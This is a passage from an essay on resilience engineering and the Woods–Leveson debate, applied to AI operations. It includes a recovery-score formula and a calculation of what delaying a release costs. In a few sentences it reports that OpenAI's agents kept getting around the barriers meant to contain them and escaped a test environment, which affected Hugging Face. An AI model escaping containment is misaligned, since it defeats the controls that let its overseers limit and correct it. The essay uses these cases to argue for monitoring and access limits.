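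### Can an AI notice that its picture is wrong?

Another objection to transferring the theory is that Woods and his colleagues drew it from skilled people such as nurses, pilots and engineers. Woods treats this as a reason for caution, because people can *reframe*, or replace their picture of a situation when events contradict it. He told No Way Out that machines do not reframe and that nobody has tried to build one that would. He adds that people also find reframing hard, because evidence against their own view is uncomfortable. NASA's managers, for example, kept to their view of foam for twenty years.

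Evidence from 2026 suggests his claim about machines is too sweeping. OpenAI's agents kept finding new ways around the barriers meant to contain them, so they were adapting to surprises, though against their owner's interests. They changed their methods, but may not have changed their understanding of the situation.

Results from more ordinary work are mixed. Kuaishou's diagnostic system was right in most emergencies but had trouble when several faults spread at once, and AI code reviewers did worse on a company's private code than on public code. Both results suggest that unfamiliar conditions still reduce performance, though neither tests reframing directly. A direct test would give an AI a wrong initial interpretation, gradually supply contrary evidence, and record when the AI began to doubt the interpretation. People should take the same test, because the useful comparison is with actual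 human performance.

The best evidence that AI strengthens resilience comes from the engineers who built the systems at Meta and Kuaishou. Their systems work at any hour and shorten the time it takes to find out what is wrong during an outage. Hugging Face's own AI also helped it notice the intrusion before OpenAI did. A small company could not employ enough analysts around the clock to do the same. Frank Schweitzer, who studies complex systems at ETH Zurich, sees a role for AI before trouble starts. His *Resilience* (2026) lists AI tools among the sources for computer models of how organisations break down and recover.

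Woods's proposals leave room for this. He wants computers to drive displays that let people find the answer themselves, because the computer's own answer will sometimes be wrong. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which tasks to hand over. The case for using AI to notice trouble and find causes is well supported. The case for letting it decide and act without a person is weaker, because a wrong action adds to the load, while a wrong suggestion may only waste a few minutes.

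### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Some critics doubt that resilience engineering is sound even for the industries it came from. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, treats it as one of several names for a single movement, along with "Safety-II" and "Safety Differently". Hollnagel uses "Safety-II" for safety work that tries to increase the number of things that go right, in contrast to "Safety-I", which reacts to things that go wrong.

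Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that Safety-I is almost nothing like what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. They have always tried to prevent accidents before they happen. In her 2026 paper, she points out that hospitals do not wait for an outbreak before they sterilise their instruments.

She also finds Hollnagel's terms too vague to use. A chemical plant might meet its daily quota (something going right) and release more poison (something going wrong), so more of one does not guarantee less of the other. She does not trust success as a guide to safety, because a long run without accidents leaves the danger unchanged and makes people overconfident. She finds no method in the Safety-II literature for anticipating what might go wrong, although its proponents urge everyone to do so.

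Only some of this criticism applies to Woods. Saturation is a more definite idea than "things going right", and he warns against relying on past success as firmly as Leveson does. But he cannot disown Safety-II entirely, because *Safety II professionals*, by Provan, Woods and colleagues, uses the label for its own proposal, "guided adaptability", which it contrasts with centralised control. Leveson's complaint about history also applies to *Prologue*, the opening of the 2006 volume, where Woods and Hollnagel write that hindsight has often dominated efforts to improve safety.

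Leveson and resilience engineers differ more deeply on how much to rely on people's ability to adapt. According to Hochstein's blog post *safe by design* (2020), Leveson considers a system dangerous if it depends on its operators to adapt, because that dependence means the designers have not controlled the hazards. Resilience engineers answer that every design is incomplete, so operators will always have to adapt. Hochstein agrees with both.

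The two sides are closer than this suggests. Leveson wants designs that let people be flexible and handle unexpected events. Woods told No Way Out that adaptive capacity is an essential addition to other safety work, not a replacement for it, and that the ways people fill gaps are not always wise. They differ mainly about what to prioritize. Leveson would eliminate a hazard if possible, then make it rarer, and only then limit the damage. In her example of medical tubing, if the connectors for oxygen and medicine have different shapes, even a tired person can't mix them up.

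Her order makes sense for AI agents wherever designers can list the hazards. An agent without the password to a payment system cannot misuse it, and removing the password takes less work than watching the agent all day. But prevention is not enough, as OpenAI found when its agents got out of an environment designed to contain them.

Neither side can settle the argument with case studies, because an accident investigation turns up enough facts to support several theories. Both sides' readings fit two accidents at the oil company BP, the explosions at its Texas City refinery in 2005 and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010. Leveson cites both as disasters at organisations that faithfully followed the principles of "high reliability organisations", a rival school of safety research, while Woods cites them as cases of a very rich company that cut costs while its staff kept equipment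 going with workarounds.

Resilience engineers are also vulnerable to the hindsight bias they criticise. They choose many of their cases after a collapse, when they already know which warnings mattered. Even when software engineers caught a fault in time, the companies picked the case afterwards.

### Attempts to measure resilience

Woods's fourth direction is for companies to manage their capacity for manoeuvre. The study of the Fyra trains found no sign that anyone had tracked this capacity, and the researchers had no way to calculate it. They suggested, among other things, periodically challenging an organisation to see whether it could stretch.

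Engineers at Colorado State University have proposed a formula for a related quantity. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, call resilience a poorly defined characteristic that is difficult to measure. They score how well a system recovers from a failure as

ρ = (1 − q) × (1 − t / (M − f)),

where M is the system's planned lifetime, f is the time of the failure and t is the time that recovery takes. The term q is the reliability that the system has lost once it is running again, compared with a new one. An instant and complete recovery scores 1.

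Suppose a machine with a planned life of 1,000 days fails on day 600, and a 4-day repair leaves it with 95 percent reliability, so q is 0.05. Its score is 0.95 × (1 − 4/400), or 0.94. If it instead fails on day 990 and gets the same repair, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 4/10), or 0.57. The scores differ only because less of the machine's planned life was left the second time. For a cloud service with no planned end, M is unlimited and the length of an outage hardly affects the score.

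The formula measures rebound, the first of Woods's four meanings of resilience. It gives a score after a failure, but a manager wants a warning beforehand. Paglioni and colleagues present it as a first approach, and using it at least requires people to define recovery.

Ecologists measure recovery time, which comes closer to a warning. Schweitzer explains that a lake under stress recovers more slowly from each successive drought, a pattern researchers call "critical slowing down". If recovery takes too long, the next drought arrives before the lake has recovered. The clerk in the earlier example behaves the same way. A backlog of 20 jobs takes 4 hours to clear when the clerk has plenty of time and 40 hours when the clerk is nearly saturated. Dividing the backlog by the time gives the clerk's spare capacity, which is 5 jobs an hour in the first case and half a job an hour in the second.

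A company could estimate its reviewers' capacity for manoeuvre without waiting for a disaster by timing how long they take to clear the code changes that pile up over a public holiday. It would also have to check how carefully they read, since reviewers can clear a queue quickly by approving changes unread. The measure covers only familiar work, and some systems fail without slowing down first. But it would let researchers make a testable prediction. They could rank fifty teams by spare capacity, wait for real surprises, and see whether the teams with the least recover most slowly. If a ranking by ordinary workload predicted recovery just as well, Woods's concept would add little.

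For now, resilience engineering has a plausible account of how systems fail and useful questions for designers, but little evidence about how much its remedies help. Leveson's rival approach has a similar gap. She credits safety engineering with aviation's large improvement in safety, which has other possible explanations.

### What waiting costs

The field's evidence is weak, which is a reason to be careful about delaying useful systems on its advice. Woods does not ask for a halt. He told No Way Out that removing complexity usually removes the advantage that came with it, so organisations have to "outmaneuver" the complexity instead. But several of his directions take time to follow, and patients or customers go without a useful tool in the meantime.

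Suppose a hospital tool would prevent 10 deaths a month but has a 5 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw that would kill 200 people before anyone noticed. If the flaw exists, a month of joint testing would find it half the time. On average, the test would save 0.05 × 0.5 × 200, or 5 lives, but 10 people would die during the delay whom the tool would have saved, so the hospital should not wait. If the chance of a flaw were above 10 percent, the test would be worth the delay.

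If better monitoring halves the time before staff notice the flaw, and so halves the deaths, it also saves 5 lives on average, and the hospital can install it while the tool is in use. Monitoring, limits on what an agent can access, and rehearsed ways to stop it need not delay a release for long. They are a sensible place to start when nobody knows whether the chance of a flaw is 5 percent or 20 percent.

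The calculation assumes that the same people benefit from the tool and bear its risks. This is roughly true of patients in one hospital. Hugging Face had nothing to gain from OpenAI's test of its agents, and a delay would not have harmed it. When outsiders bear the risk, a company's estimate of what it loses by waiting is a poor guide to how long it should test.
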